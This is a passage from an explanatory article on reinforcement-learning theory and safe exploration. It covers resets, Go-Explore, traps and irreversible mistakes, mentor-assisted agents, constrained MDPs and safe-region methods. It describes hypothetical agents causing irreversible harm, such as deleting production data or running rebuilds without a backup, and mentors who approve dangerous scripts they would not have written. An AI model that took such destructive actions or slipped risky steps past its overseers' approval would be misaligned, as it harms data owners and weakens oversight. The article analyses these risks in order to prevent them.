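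The decoys no longer work if the agent can restore an individual image. At the last stage, it can load the same image repeatedly and try both buttons. One button always gives a reward for a real image and the other always does for a decoy, while in the dead end each button gives a reward half of the time. Once the agent has sorted the images at the last stage, it can use them to sort the earlier ones.

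This is the idea behind PLHR, an algorithm for hybrid resets by Krishnamurthy and colleagues. PLHR samples images from μ and builds a small MDP on them that predicts the value of every policy in the set. It works when a limited number of hidden states produce all the images and μ satisfies a strong coverage condition. The number of samples is then polynomial, which proves that combining the two kinds of reset can avoid exponential growth. However, the published bound is too large to help plan a training run, because it contains the horizon to the 39th power, a factor that exceeds 10⁵⁰ at H = 20.

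### How much depends on coverage

Because the decoys reverse the last button, no policy in the set is optimal from every image. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore left open whether μ-resets would be enough if the set contained the optimal policy. Li answers in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (August 2026) that they would not be enough, although stronger coverage reduces the number of samples needed.

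Suppose first that μ covers every state in proportion to how often any policy can reach it. Li describes a lock with a concentrability coefficient of at most 4 that takes exp(Ω(H)) attempts, which is at least exponential in the horizon H. A second combination follows the first and serves only to hide information. An agent working backwards from the middle learns nothing unless it already knows the second combination, which it can find only by guessing.

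A stronger condition, *pushforward concentrability*, requires μ to cover every state in proportion to how likely it is after any single action in any state. A state that one action usually leads to must then have a substantial share of μ, even if no policy can often reach the state where that action is taken. Under this condition, the learner needs exp(Θ(√H)) attempts, which is exponential only in the square root of the horizon and cannot be reduced in general.

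The improvement comes from learning several steps at a time. PSDP works backwards one step at a time, and its error can multiply by the coverage coefficient C at each step. Li's algorithm divides 100 steps into ten blocks of ten and tries random action sequences within each block. With two actions, each block has 2¹⁰ possible sequences. The error multiplies only at the nine boundaries between blocks. With C = 8, the main factor in the bound is 16²⁰, or about 10²⁴. That is far smaller than the roughly 10³⁰ attempts needed to guess the whole sequence, but both numbers are too large to be practical.

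Li proves the upper bound in full but only sketches the lower bounds, omitting the formal information-theoretic arguments. Li also states that the results were obtained with the AI model GPT 5.6 Pro. None of this is in itself a reason to doubt the lower bounds, but the result is new, so there has been little time to check them independently.

These lower bounds concern worst cases. They show that resets alone do not guarantee fast learning, but a learner with resets may still learn quickly in a particular simulator. Real environments usually give more clues than a disguised lock, since similar images tend to come from similar situations and partial success often earns some reward.

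### Resets in game-playing agents

The famous game-playing agents used resets in different ways, but they all trained on a huge amount of play. DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent trained on about 38 days of play for each game and always began at the start of a game. OpenAI Five, which beat the Dota 2 world champions in 2019, also began its games from the start. It played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 in ten months, some 54,000 times what one copy of the game running at normal speed would have provided. Much of its success came from games that were easy to run in parallel, without any returns to states in the middle of a game.

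Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) point out in *First return, then explore* that many successes of this period also relied on reward functions that designers had carefully made informative.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned chess from about 44 million games against itself in nine hours. Each game began from the starting position, but before every move the program searched through possible continuations, returning to the current position after each. Mhammedi and colleagues count this as local simulator access, which AlphaZero uses both in training and in play against opponents. It cannot take back a move in a real game, but it has the exact rules, so it can simulate the move first. Its successor, MuZero, searches in a learned model instead.

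Go-Explore relies much more directly on returning to earlier states. Ecoffet and colleagues designed it for games like Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player needs a long sequence of correct actions to earn any reward. They argue that earlier agents failed at such games because the agents lost track of promising places they had found, and because their random exploratory actions kept them from getting back there.

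Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has visited. It treats game frames that look alike at low resolution as one place, or *cell*, and stores the best route to each. It then repeatedly picks a cell, restores the saved game, takes up to 100 mostly random actions and adds any new cells to the archive. This is similar to returning to the furthest stage of the lock, with cells used to tell the stages apart.

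Each route found this way is a fixed list of button presses, so it fails as soon as the game behaves slightly differently. In a second phase, Go-Explore uses the routes as demonstrations to train a policy on a randomised version of the game. The resulting policies averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier agent and 4,753 for an average human. On Pitfall, the policies averaged 6,954, slightly above the human average, while earlier agents had scored nothing under the same test conditions.

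Resets alone do not explain these scores. *Go-Explore* (2019), an earlier paper on the method, notes that the classical search algorithm UCT scores zero on Montezuma's Revenge, even though it can also return to earlier states. The game has too many states for UCT to search effectively. Go-Explore adds a record of where it has been and a rule for choosing where to go next.

Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a version that starts from the beginning and uses a learned policy to return to the chosen cell, instead of restoring a saved game. Both versions in the following comparison had extra information about the game, such as the player's room and position.

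| Game | With restored games | Without restored games |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 1,731,645 | 97,728 |
| Pitfall | 102,571 | 20,093 |

Restoring games appears to help a lot, but the ratios don't isolate its effect, because the two versions also differ in how they explore and train, and the scores of the version without restores were still rising when its training ended. Even that version scored about eight times as high on Montezuma's Revenge as the best earlier agent, which did not have the extra information.

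In a similar comparison, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, with a reward only at the end. A standard algorithm, PPO, earned no reward in a billion frames. Another agent received a bonus for reaching rarely visited cells, defined in the same way as Go-Explore's. It also found no reward and reached only a fraction of the cells that Go-Explore discovered in about 20 million frames. Go-Explore restored saved states and kept an archive, while the other agent did neither, so the fifty-fold difference in frames reflects both.

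Go-Explore still needed a great deal of play, which is easy to generate in a simulator. Its second phase on Atari took so much computation that Ecoffet and colleagues ran it on only 11 of the 55 games. During that phase they saved a copy of the policy every 13.9 million frames, about 65 hours of play at normal speed. The version that restored no saved games also depended on being able to fail and then start a new game.

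## Can an agent learn safely if some mistakes are permanent?

Every version of Go-Explore could start a new game after failing. An agent with a single continuous run cannot start over, and a short calculation proves that no learning rule can make up for this by itself. Most reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. A smaller body of work allows permanent mistakes but lets the agent ask someone for help.

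### Heaven or Hell

In what Plaut and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to Heaven, where it receives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to Hell, where it receives 0. The agent can never leave either place, and it has no way to find out beforehand which action leads where.

Suppose the agent picks the first action with probability p and then continues for T steps.

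| | World where the first action leads to Heaven | World where the second action leads to Heaven |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ending up in Hell | 1 − p | p |
| Expected loss | (1 − p)T | pT |

The two losses add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more, whatever the value of p. An agent that flips a coin loses T/2 in both worlds, and no other rule has a better worst case. In the worse world, the agent's average loss per step is therefore at least 1/2 however long it runs, whereas a successful learner's average loss would shrink towards zero. The agent finds out which world it is in only after it has made the irreversible choice.

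Refusing to choose does not help either. Suppose a third action safely earns 1/2 per step and leaves the agent where it is. An agent that always takes this action loses T/2 compared with a policy that goes to Heaven. If it mixes all three actions, its losses in the two worlds still add up to T.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a similar proof and concludes that the agent needs prior knowledge of its environment. Kosoy considers this a modest requirement, since people already have the knowledge for any task they can do themselves. The hard part is getting that knowledge into the algorithm. The proof concerns guarantees that must hold in both worlds, so an engineer who is 99% sure that the first action is the good one can build an agent that takes it, with an expected loss of T/100. However, the engineer's confidence must come from a source other than the agent's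 own trials.

### How standard guarantees avoid the problem

Heaven or Hell is easy with resets. An agent that starts over every 100 steps loses at most 100 steps before it knows which action to take.

When an agent cannot be reset, theorists usually assume a *communicating* MDP, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) analyses an algorithm for this setting called UCRL2. The algorithm keeps track of all the MDPs that are statistically compatible with its observations, picks the one with the highest achievable average reward, and follows the best policy for that MDP. As with the exploration bonuses described earlier, the agent either earns the high reward it expected or collects data that correct its estimate. UCRL2 computes a new policy whenever the number of times it has taken some action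 in some state has doubled since the current policy began.

With probability at least 1−δ, the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is at most

34 · D · S · √( A · T · log(T/δ) )

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and D the diameter, as before. The diameter appears because an experiment may take the agent to a bad part of the MDP, and the agent may then need up to D steps to get back. In Heaven or Hell there is no way back, so D is infinite, as it was for the database without a backup.

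Regret can be large even when the diameter is finite. Jaksch and colleagues proved that for every algorithm there is an MDP of diameter D on which its expected regret is at least 0.015 · √(DSAT), provided that the MDP and T are large enough. A learner may therefore lose more when recovery takes longer, and a trap, from which recovery is impossible, is the extreme case. The upper bound is useful only for very long runs. For the database with a backup, where D is 510 hours, it exceeds the largest possible loss for roughly the first 18 million years, with δ at 5%. UCRL2 would probably learn to look after this database much sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

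UCRL2's optimism is dangerous if the MDP has traps. When an untried action might lead to Heaven, UCRL2 assumes it does and tries it. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for low regret across a sufficiently general class of environments eventually enter every trap they come across.

### Agents that must try everything

Some definitions of regret avoid the problem by comparing the agent with other policies that start from whatever state it has reached. An agent in Hell then counts as a success, because no other policy could do better from there.

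*Asymptotic optimality* is an undemanding standard of this kind. It requires the agent's expected future reward to approach the best available from its current position, in every environment that a computer program could describe. The agent may take as long as it likes and need not make up for past losses. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that requiring even this standard is dangerous.

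Their theorem assumes "No Heaven", which means that no course of action in the true environment brings near-maximal reward forever. The database satisfies this assumption, since even always patching earns only about 0.92 an hour in the long run and no policy avoids faults altogether. Under this assumption, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity with even a small fixed chance of bringing it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent with no means of harming itself has presumably lost most of its other powers too.

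The database example illustrates the proof. Suppose the agent rebuilds the storage 20 times and then never does so again. Some computer program describes an environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the 21st rebuild and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience so far fits both environments equally well. In the second environment, an agent that stops at 20 never comes close to the best available reward, so it is not asymptotically optimal. The same argument rules out stopping after any other number of rebuilds. More generally, an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying every plan that a program could describe, in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. If each rebuild has a 10% chance of destroying the data, the data survive 100 rebuilds in about one in 38,000 runs, and they will eventually be destroyed if the rebuilding never stops.

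One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he couldn't be sure and might be missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

An agent that weighs possibilities by their probability can decide to stop exploring. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while another gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that the date will never come, and it discounts future rewards at γ = 0.9. At the start, testing the second action once raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed test at step 100, the agent puts the chance that the date will ever come at under 1%. Another test is then worth at most about 0.46, less than the 0.5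 from the first action, so the agent never tests again. If the date was step 1,000, the agent will miss the higher reward from then on. Cohen and colleagues still consider this behaviour reasonable, given what the alternative leads to.

The theorem gives no estimate of how soon the destruction comes. It also applies only to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. A designer who rules out a miracle on the 21st rebuild can build an agent that stops at 20, but this design again uses knowledge the agent did not get from its own trials.

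### Asking a mentor

A *mentor* can supply this knowledge while the agent works. In Heaven or Hell, the agent needs to ask only one question of a mentor who knows the way. An agent that asked at every step would be safe, but the mentor would be making every decision. A useful guarantee must therefore limit the agent's losses and ensure that it asks less often over time.

Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the mentor behaves, and drops any that become too improbable. The mentor must never enter a trap and must take one of the best long-run actions with at least some minimum probability. At regular intervals, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action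 under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the agent takes the action, which must be safe because the mentor never enters traps. Otherwise, it lets the mentor decide and watches.

If h is the effective horizon, the regret is on the order of h^(3/4) and the number of delegated decisions is on the order of h^(1/4). Leaving out constants, a horizon of 10,000 steps would mean a regret of about 1,000 and about ten delegated decisions. The constants matter a great deal because they grow with the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, the regret bound is informative only if the horizon is longer than about 10¹² steps.

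Kosoy's theorem compares the agent with the best possible policy, so the agent can end up performing much better than its mentor. In a problem without traps, even a mentor who acts at random would meet the theorem's conditions. The mentor mainly shows which actions are safe, and the agent works out for itself which of them are good.

In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard and colleagues (2019) give the learner a different kind of help: it specifies a policy, and an outside source reports what happens when that policy runs. In a large class of MDPs with traps, their algorithm's regret, in a form they call active regret, grows with √T, while the number of steps it needs from the outside source grows only with the logarithm of T. However, Plaut and colleagues point out that these bounds depend on roughly how bad an irreversible action can be, and that in the worst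 case both the regret and the requests grow in proportion to T. The outside source also needs somewhere safe to run the policies, such as a spare database if a policy might destroy the original.

Both results assume a finite number of states, so the agent can eventually ask about each one. In a large system, the agent may never see the same state twice. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that does not depend on repeated states. It considers every computable environment and explores only by letting its mentor act, which it does more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of letting the mentor act falls to zero.

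*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) adds protection against kinds of failure that the designers have not thought of. Its agent takes its most probable models of the world, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value across those models. Suppose the database agent, with no backup, gives 97% probability to a model in which rebuilding always works and 3% to one in which rebuilding destroys the data one time in ten. At β = 0.95, the agent considers only the first model and rebuilds. At β = 0.98, it considers both and patches, because always patching is worth about 88 in either model, while always rebuilding is worth about 75 in the second. An agent that maximised expected reward would rebuild, because the 3% chance that the second model is right is too small to outweigh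 the gain from rebuilding in the first.

To decide whether to ask the mentor, the pessimistic agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and estimates how well that mentor would do in that world. It asks if the estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. As with Mentee, the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and stops asking.

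This comparison again starts from the agent's current situation, so it would not penalise an agent that had already ruined everything. The safety guarantee comes from a separate theorem about precedents. For any event up to a chosen level of complexity, the designers can set β high enough that, with probability as close to 1 as they like, the agent will never be the first to cause that event. They do not have to describe the event or even think of it. If the mentor causes it once, the theorem no longer rules out the agent causing it again. The calculations required are also intractable in general, so in practice the agent could only be approximated.

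In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues measured success by the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout, without using beliefs about possible worlds. They first showed that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks the mentor on a shrinking share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Roughly, the agent then can't use the mentor's answers in one region of states to infer the right action in another, and there are too many regions to ask about.

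The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, such as the class of rules that patch the database when the share of failed requests is below some cut-off and rebuild it otherwise. An adversary who could choose every state exactly could still cause any number of mistakes by repeatedly choosing states where the agent was unsure of the cut-off. For classes like this, Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the states are partly random, so they cannot all cluster around the cut-off. Then, as the time horizon grows, the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's goes to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks the mentor for help.

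### Using advice from similar states

An agent can avoid catastrophe and still achieve very little. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the method to MDPs where the agent must also earn reward, and which have traps, infinitely many states and no resets. They measure regret by comparing the agent and the mentor from the same starting state, so an agent that goes to Hell when the mentor would have gone to Heaven has a regret of almost T.

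Their algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. A learning program, trained on the mentor's earlier answers, proposes an action for the current state.
2. The agent looks through the unfamiliar states it has asked about, picks out those in which the mentor chose the proposed action, and finds the one closest to the current state.
3. If that state is within a distance ε, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and stores the state and the answer.
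4. Whether or not the state is familiar, the agent also asks on a small random share of steps and gives these answers to the learning program.

Suppose the state is the percentage of requests that fail and ε is 5 points. At 30%, the program proposes rebuilding, but the nearest stored state in which the mentor chose to rebuild is 45%, which is more than 5 points away, so the agent asks the mentor. The mentor says to patch, and the agent patches and stores the answer. Later, at 32%, the program proposes patching, and the agent patches without asking because the stored answer at 30% is only 2 points away.

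The mentor might have preferred to rebuild at 32%. The agent relies on an assumption called *local generalization*, which limits how much harm such a mismatch can do. If the agent takes an action that the mentor would take in a state at distance x, the probabilities of what happens next differ by at most L · x from those under the mentor's own choice in the current state. The agent does not need to know the constant L. If L is 0.5 per unit of distance, for example, following advice from a state 0.02 away changes these probabilities by at most 1 percentage point.

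The agent never uses its rewards. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it does not have to experience a disaster to learn to avoid one.

### Why both losses and questions grow more slowly than time

Plaut and colleagues prove their guarantee with three *reductions*, each of which turns a method for an easier problem into one for a harder problem.

In the easiest problem, the agent predicts what the mentor would do and sees the right answer after every prediction. If the mentor's policy is in a simple enough class, a good learner makes only about d · log T mistakes in T steps, where d measures the complexity of the class. The first reduction handles the case where the agent sees only some of the answers. The agent asks the mentor on about k randomly chosen steps and trains only on those. It makes about d · log k mistakes on them and, because they are a fair sample of all T steps, about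 (T/k) · d · log k mistakes overall.

The second reduction limits what each mistake costs. Whenever the agent acts without asking, it follows advice from a state no further than ε away, so a wrong action adds at most L · ε to the probability of catastrophe. The total extra risk is therefore at most

L · ε · (T/k) · d · log k

The familiarity check also generates questions, some of which come from mistaken proposals. The rest are needed to cover the state space with examples at most ε apart, and their number grows with 1/εⁿ, where n is the number of dimensions of the state.

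The third reduction goes from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Plaut and colleagues divide the agent's regret into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor would have reached, and the loss from choosing worse actions than the mentor would have chosen in the agent's states. For the first part, they treat a step towards worse states as the catastrophe to avoid. One such step can lose at most the reward of the whole run, so this part is at most T times the total extra risk. The second part is much smaller. The algorithm needs no change, because the agent ignores rewards and so behaves the same way whatever counts as a catastrophe, and the earlier guarantee covers every definition at once.

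It remains to choose ε and k. A smaller ε makes mistakes cheaper but requires more examples, and a larger k makes mistakes rarer but requires more random questions. Plaut and colleagues set ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The number of mistakes then grows with T^(1/(2n+2)), but the cost of each falls twice as fast in the exponent, so the total extra risk shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Multiplying by T gives a regret on the order of

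T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The number of questions grows at the same rate. The exponent is always below 1, so the average loss per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both go to zero. The next table shows this for a million steps, leaving out L, d, logarithms and other constants.

| | One dimension | Ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 3/4 | 21/22 |
| Distance that counts as familiar (ε) | 0.001 | 0.28 |
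| Mistakes | 32 | 1.9 |
| Total extra risk | 3.2% | 53% |
| Regret | 32,000 | 530,000 |
| Questions | 32,000 | 530,000 |

The agent asks on about 3% of steps in one dimension and on more than half in ten. In ten dimensions, the bound on its regret is also slightly higher than the 500,000 that an agent would lose on average by flipping a coin in Heaven or Hell. For the agent to ask on only 1% of steps, it would need 10⁸ steps in one dimension and 10⁴⁴ in ten. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but it gives no useful limit on the risk for most practical systems.

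Learning is this slow because the agent has to cover a space with many dimensions, as in nearest-neighbour Q-learning. Irreversibility does not seem to be the cause, since Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko found exactly the same exponent in 2012 for infinite-state problems in which the agent can recover from every mistake. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent existing data at the start, so that it does not need the mentor to cover the whole space.

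### Can the mentor answer in time, and correctly?

All of these guarantees depend on a mentor who replies before the agent acts. How demanding this is for the mentor depends on how often the agent makes decisions. If the one-dimensional agent makes one decision an hour, it asks its 32,000 questions over 114 years, about one every 32 hours on average. If it makes one decision a second, it asks them over nearly twelve days, about one every 32 seconds, day and night. The questions would be more frequent at first and rarer later, when fewer states are unfamiliar. The system may also deteriorate while the agent waits, which the theorems do not allow for.

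The mentor also has to be good enough, but the standard differs between algorithms. Kosoy's mentor may perform poorly but must never enter a trap. The 2025 algorithm of Plaut and colleagues allows any mentor whose policy belongs to the known class, but it guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor, so an agent that follows its mentor into Hell has no regret. Their mentor must also follow a fixed rule that gives the same answer whenever the same state comes up. Real experts get tired, disagree with each other and change their minds, and an algorithm that treats every answer as exact could learn the wrong rule from a single mistake.

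It also matters whether the mentor chooses the action or only checks it. Some methods let a person watch the agent and step in when something looks dangerous. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may never carry out a dangerous sequence of actions, because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to recognise the danger when the agent begins it. For example, a careful database administrator might well approve a forty-line migration script that corrupts the data, even though they might never write it themselves. This is a reason for the agent to ask the mentor "what would you do?" rather than "may I do this?", although approval steps in deployed products usually take the second form. Cohen and colleagues accept that if the mentor can reliably spot risky actions as they arise, stepping in only then is better, since it interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well.

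People can also help after a mistake if it is permanent only for the agent. The agents in *When to Ask for Help* rely on a person to reset the environment, and can also ask whether they could leave a given state by themselves. A person can pick up a workpiece from the floor but cannot restore deleted data without a backup, so in that case the advice has to come before the action.

### Does the agent know when a situation is new?

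An agent that asks for help only in unfamiliar states must be able to tell reliably how similar two states are. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry a similar risk of cancer, so advice about one is useful for the other. If the risk jumped between those two sizes, the spots would still be nearly identical on a measure based on size alone, and the agent would not ask. It would need a description of the state that places them far apart.

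In computer systems, a small change to a command often greatly changes its effect. Two deletion commands may differ only in whether the target is called "test" or "production", but one deletes practice data and the other deletes data the business cannot survive without. An agent that compared commands by their text would apply advice about the first to the second instead of asking for help when it most needed it.

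The 2025 algorithm needs only the correct distance to the nearest relevant example, not the features that make two states similar or the rate at which the risk changes. Plaut and colleagues concede that this amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build. The assumption is also hard to drop. They had earlier proved that avoiding catastrophe is impossible without local generalization, even if the mentor's policy comes from a simple class and the states are chosen partly at random.

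The algorithm also assumes that the agent observes the whole state. Suppose the backup service failed last night and nothing on the agent's screen shows it. The database looks exactly as it did yesterday, when the mentor said that rebuilding it was fine. The distance between the two observations is zero, so the agent rebuilds without asking, even though a failed rebuild can no longer be undone.

### What if the harm appears late?

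A learner that depends on rewards has trouble with delayed harm because it may repeat a mistake many times before the reward falls. The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues avoid this problem by ignoring rewards, but they rely on the mentor to know about the delayed harm. An administrator who has always deleted old log files, and has never needed them for an investigation, will advise the agent to do the same. If an investigation comes a year later, the logs will be gone, but the agent will have zero regret because regret is measured against the mentor's policy, which made the same mistake.

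Early warnings could help both the mentor and the agent. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent without a mentor might learn caution from bad but survivable experiences, as a person who has had serious food poisoning becomes more careful about food. A database rebuild that loses one table and recovers it would be such a warning. Their model does not include these near misses, and some disasters give no warning. For example, a working backup and one that nobody can restore may look the same until someone needs it. To prevent such disasters, the designers would have to know beforehand which actions or states are safe and build those limits into the agent.

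## Can an agent explore within limits it knows to be safe?

One way to limit harm is to count it separately from reward. A *constrained MDP* gives every step a safety cost as well as a reward, and the policy must keep its expected total cost below a limit. Suppose the agent looks after the database that has a backup, and each loss of the database has a safety cost of 1. The owner sets the limit at 0.1, with costs discounted like rewards. As before, always patching a degraded database is worth about 88 and always rebuilding it about 92. Always patching has no safety cost, but always rebuilding has an expected cost of about 0.29, which exceeds the limit.

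### Putting a price on harm

The *Lagrangian method* turns a constrained MDP into a series of ordinary ones. It puts a price λ on each unit of cost, finds the policy with the highest reward minus λ times cost, and then adjusts the price:

λ ← λ + η · (expected cost − limit)

Here η sets the size of the adjustment, and λ never falls below 0. When λ is 0, the database agent always rebuilds and its losses exceed the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 14, the 4 extra points of reward no longer make up for 0.29 losses, and the agent switches to patching. Its losses are now below the limit, so λ falls until the agent goes back to rebuilding. From then on, λ hovers around 14 and the agent keeps switching between the two.

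*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) analyses a version that returns a mixture of all these policies. The agent draws one at random at the start and keeps to it. In the example, it draws the rebuilding policy about 35% of the time, and averaged over the draws, the expected cost is 0.1 and the value is about 90. The mixture meets the limit, but an agent that has drawn the rebuilding policy has an expected cost of nearly three times the limit.

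An average limit also permits some catastrophes. If the limit is 0.01 expected catastrophes per episode, 10,000 training episodes may include 100. To keep the expected number to 0.01 for all of training, the owner would have to set the limit at one in a million per episode. Checking such a low risk by trial would take about three million episodes without a catastrophe, far more than the training itself.

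Moreover, the limit often applies only to the final policy. The Lagrangian agent above begins by rebuilding, and finds the right penalty only by exceeding the limit. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) notes that many well-known algorithms for constrained MDPs do not ensure safety during learning.

### What a strict limit costs

Vaswani and colleagues compare two standards for the final policy: *relaxed feasibility*, which lets it exceed the limit by up to ε, and *strict feasibility*, which allows no excess. The next table applies their bounds, again without constants and logarithms, to the earlier example with 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1.

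| | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | S·A / ((1−γ)³ε²) | S·A / ((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²) |
| Count for ζ = 0.1 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁶ |
| Time at a million samples a second | 2.8 hours | About 300 years |

The *slack* ζ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay within the limit. In the database example it is 0.1, because always patching has a cost of 0 and the limit is 0.1. The factor 1/ζ² therefore multiplies the number of samples by 100, and the two extra factors of the horizon multiply it by another 10,000.

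To meet a strict limit, a learner with imperfect estimates has to aim for a slightly tighter one. When the slack is small, even a little tightening can rule out much better policies. In the hardest problems, each unit of tightening reduces reward by about 1/((1−γ)ζ), which is 1,000 here. To lose at most 1 unit of reward, the learner can tighten the limit by only 0.001, so it has to estimate costs to within 0.001. That is a thousand times more precise than estimating them to within 1, and takes a million times as many samples. In the database example, each unit of tightening reduces reward by only 14, so meeting a strict limit would take far fewer extra samples.

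Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid needing the extra samples in the worst case. But relaxed feasibility takes no more samples than learning without a limit, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. The factor 1/ζ² appears again for a strict limit in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025). *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) extends the method to several limits by tightening each one.

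In all of these results, the learner samples from a generative model, so it can delete practice databases without doing harm. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) removes the generative model, and the agent learns in episodes instead. The bounds become SAH³/ε² for a relaxed limit and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for a strict one, so the agent does not need many more samples without a simulator. The paper derives these bounds from upper bounds on regret and on violations during learning, and an agent can satisfy such an upper bound and still break the limit some of the time.

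Whoever sets up a constrained MDP has to know which events count as harm. Vaswani and colleagues assume that the learner knows the cost of every action in every state. If the owner assigns a cost to losing the database but none to leaking it, a policy can meet the strictest limit and still leak customer data.

### Expanding a safe region

A different family of methods aims to keep the agent safe at every step of learning. These methods start from a few states or settings that engineers already know to be safe and work outwards. SafeOpt, introduced by Sui and colleagues in 2015, does this for settings the agent can try in any order, such as the speed of a pump.

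In a made-up example, a pump's vibration must stay below an alarm level, and the margin between the two changes by at most 1 unit for each percentage point of speed. The engineers know that 50% speed is safe.

1. The agent runs the pump at 50% and estimates that the margin there is between 5 and 7.
2. Even if it is only 5, the margin at 55% can't be below 0. The agent adds all speeds up to 55% to the safe set.
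3. It runs the pump at 55%, finds a margin of at least 3, and extends the safe set to 58%.
4. It continues until no further measurement could add a new speed.

The estimates come from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from noisy measurements and gives an uncertainty range for every point, measured or not.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extends this method to agents that have to travel between states. Before the agent enters a new state, the safe estimates nearby must imply that the state is safe. The agent must also be able to reach it from the safe set, and to return through states it has already classified as safe. Among the states that meet these conditions, the agent looks for those where a favourable measurement would enlarge the safe set, and takes the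 shortest safe path to the most uncertain one.

Turchetta and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated rover with real height maps of Mars. The area was 120 by 70 metres and contained a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, but the algorithm used a limit of 25° for caution. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe action.

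| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Full algorithm | No unsafe action, over 80% of the safely reachable area explored |
| Without seeking to enlarge the safe set | No unsafe action, only a small part explored |
| Without the return condition | Soon stuck with no safe path to its next target |
| Without the slope limit | Drove over the crater's edge and later attempted an unsafe action |
| Random exploration | Attempted an unsafe action after exploring for a while |

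The task was exploration, so the area covered measures reward. The comparison is good evidence that the rover needed both the slope limit and the return condition.

However, the theorem's guarantee did not cover these runs. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1−δ, the agent never takes an unsafe action and eventually explores the whole region it can safely reach. The experiment used much narrower ranges of uncertainty than the theorem requires. With δ at 5%, the theorem's formula would have made them hundreds of times wider by the end of the run, and the rover would have explored much less. Turchetta and colleagues chose the narrower ranges to show that less cautious settings can also be safe in practice. They also had to tune the model's parameters to make the rover both safe and reasonably thorough.

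This method requires a starting region known to be safe, without which the agent cannot begin. It also requires a correct assumption about smoothness and knowledge of where each action leads. If the pump has a resonance at 57%, its vibration may rise much faster than the assumed 1 unit per percentage point. The agent would then classify 57% as safe and damage the pump the first time it tries that setting.

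### Being able to get home

The earlier paper *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety entirely by the ability to return. A policy is safe at the 90% level, for example, if an agent recalled at a random time has at least a 90% probability of getting back to its home state, given what it believes about the environment.

This definition applies to whole policies because a list of safe actions may not be enough. For example, suppose each rebuild of a database without a backup carries a 10% risk of permanent data loss. At a safety level of 80%, the agent can rebuild twice, with an 81% chance of keeping the data. It can't rebuild a third time, because that would lower the chance to 73%, even though the state and the action are the same as in the first two rebuilds.

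The agent must also be able to find the way back. Suppose one of two backup copies is good, but restoring the bad one overwrites the good one. An agent that cannot tell them apart can be certain that a way back exists and still have only a 50% chance of finding it. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return policy that works with high enough probability across all the environments the agent considers possible.

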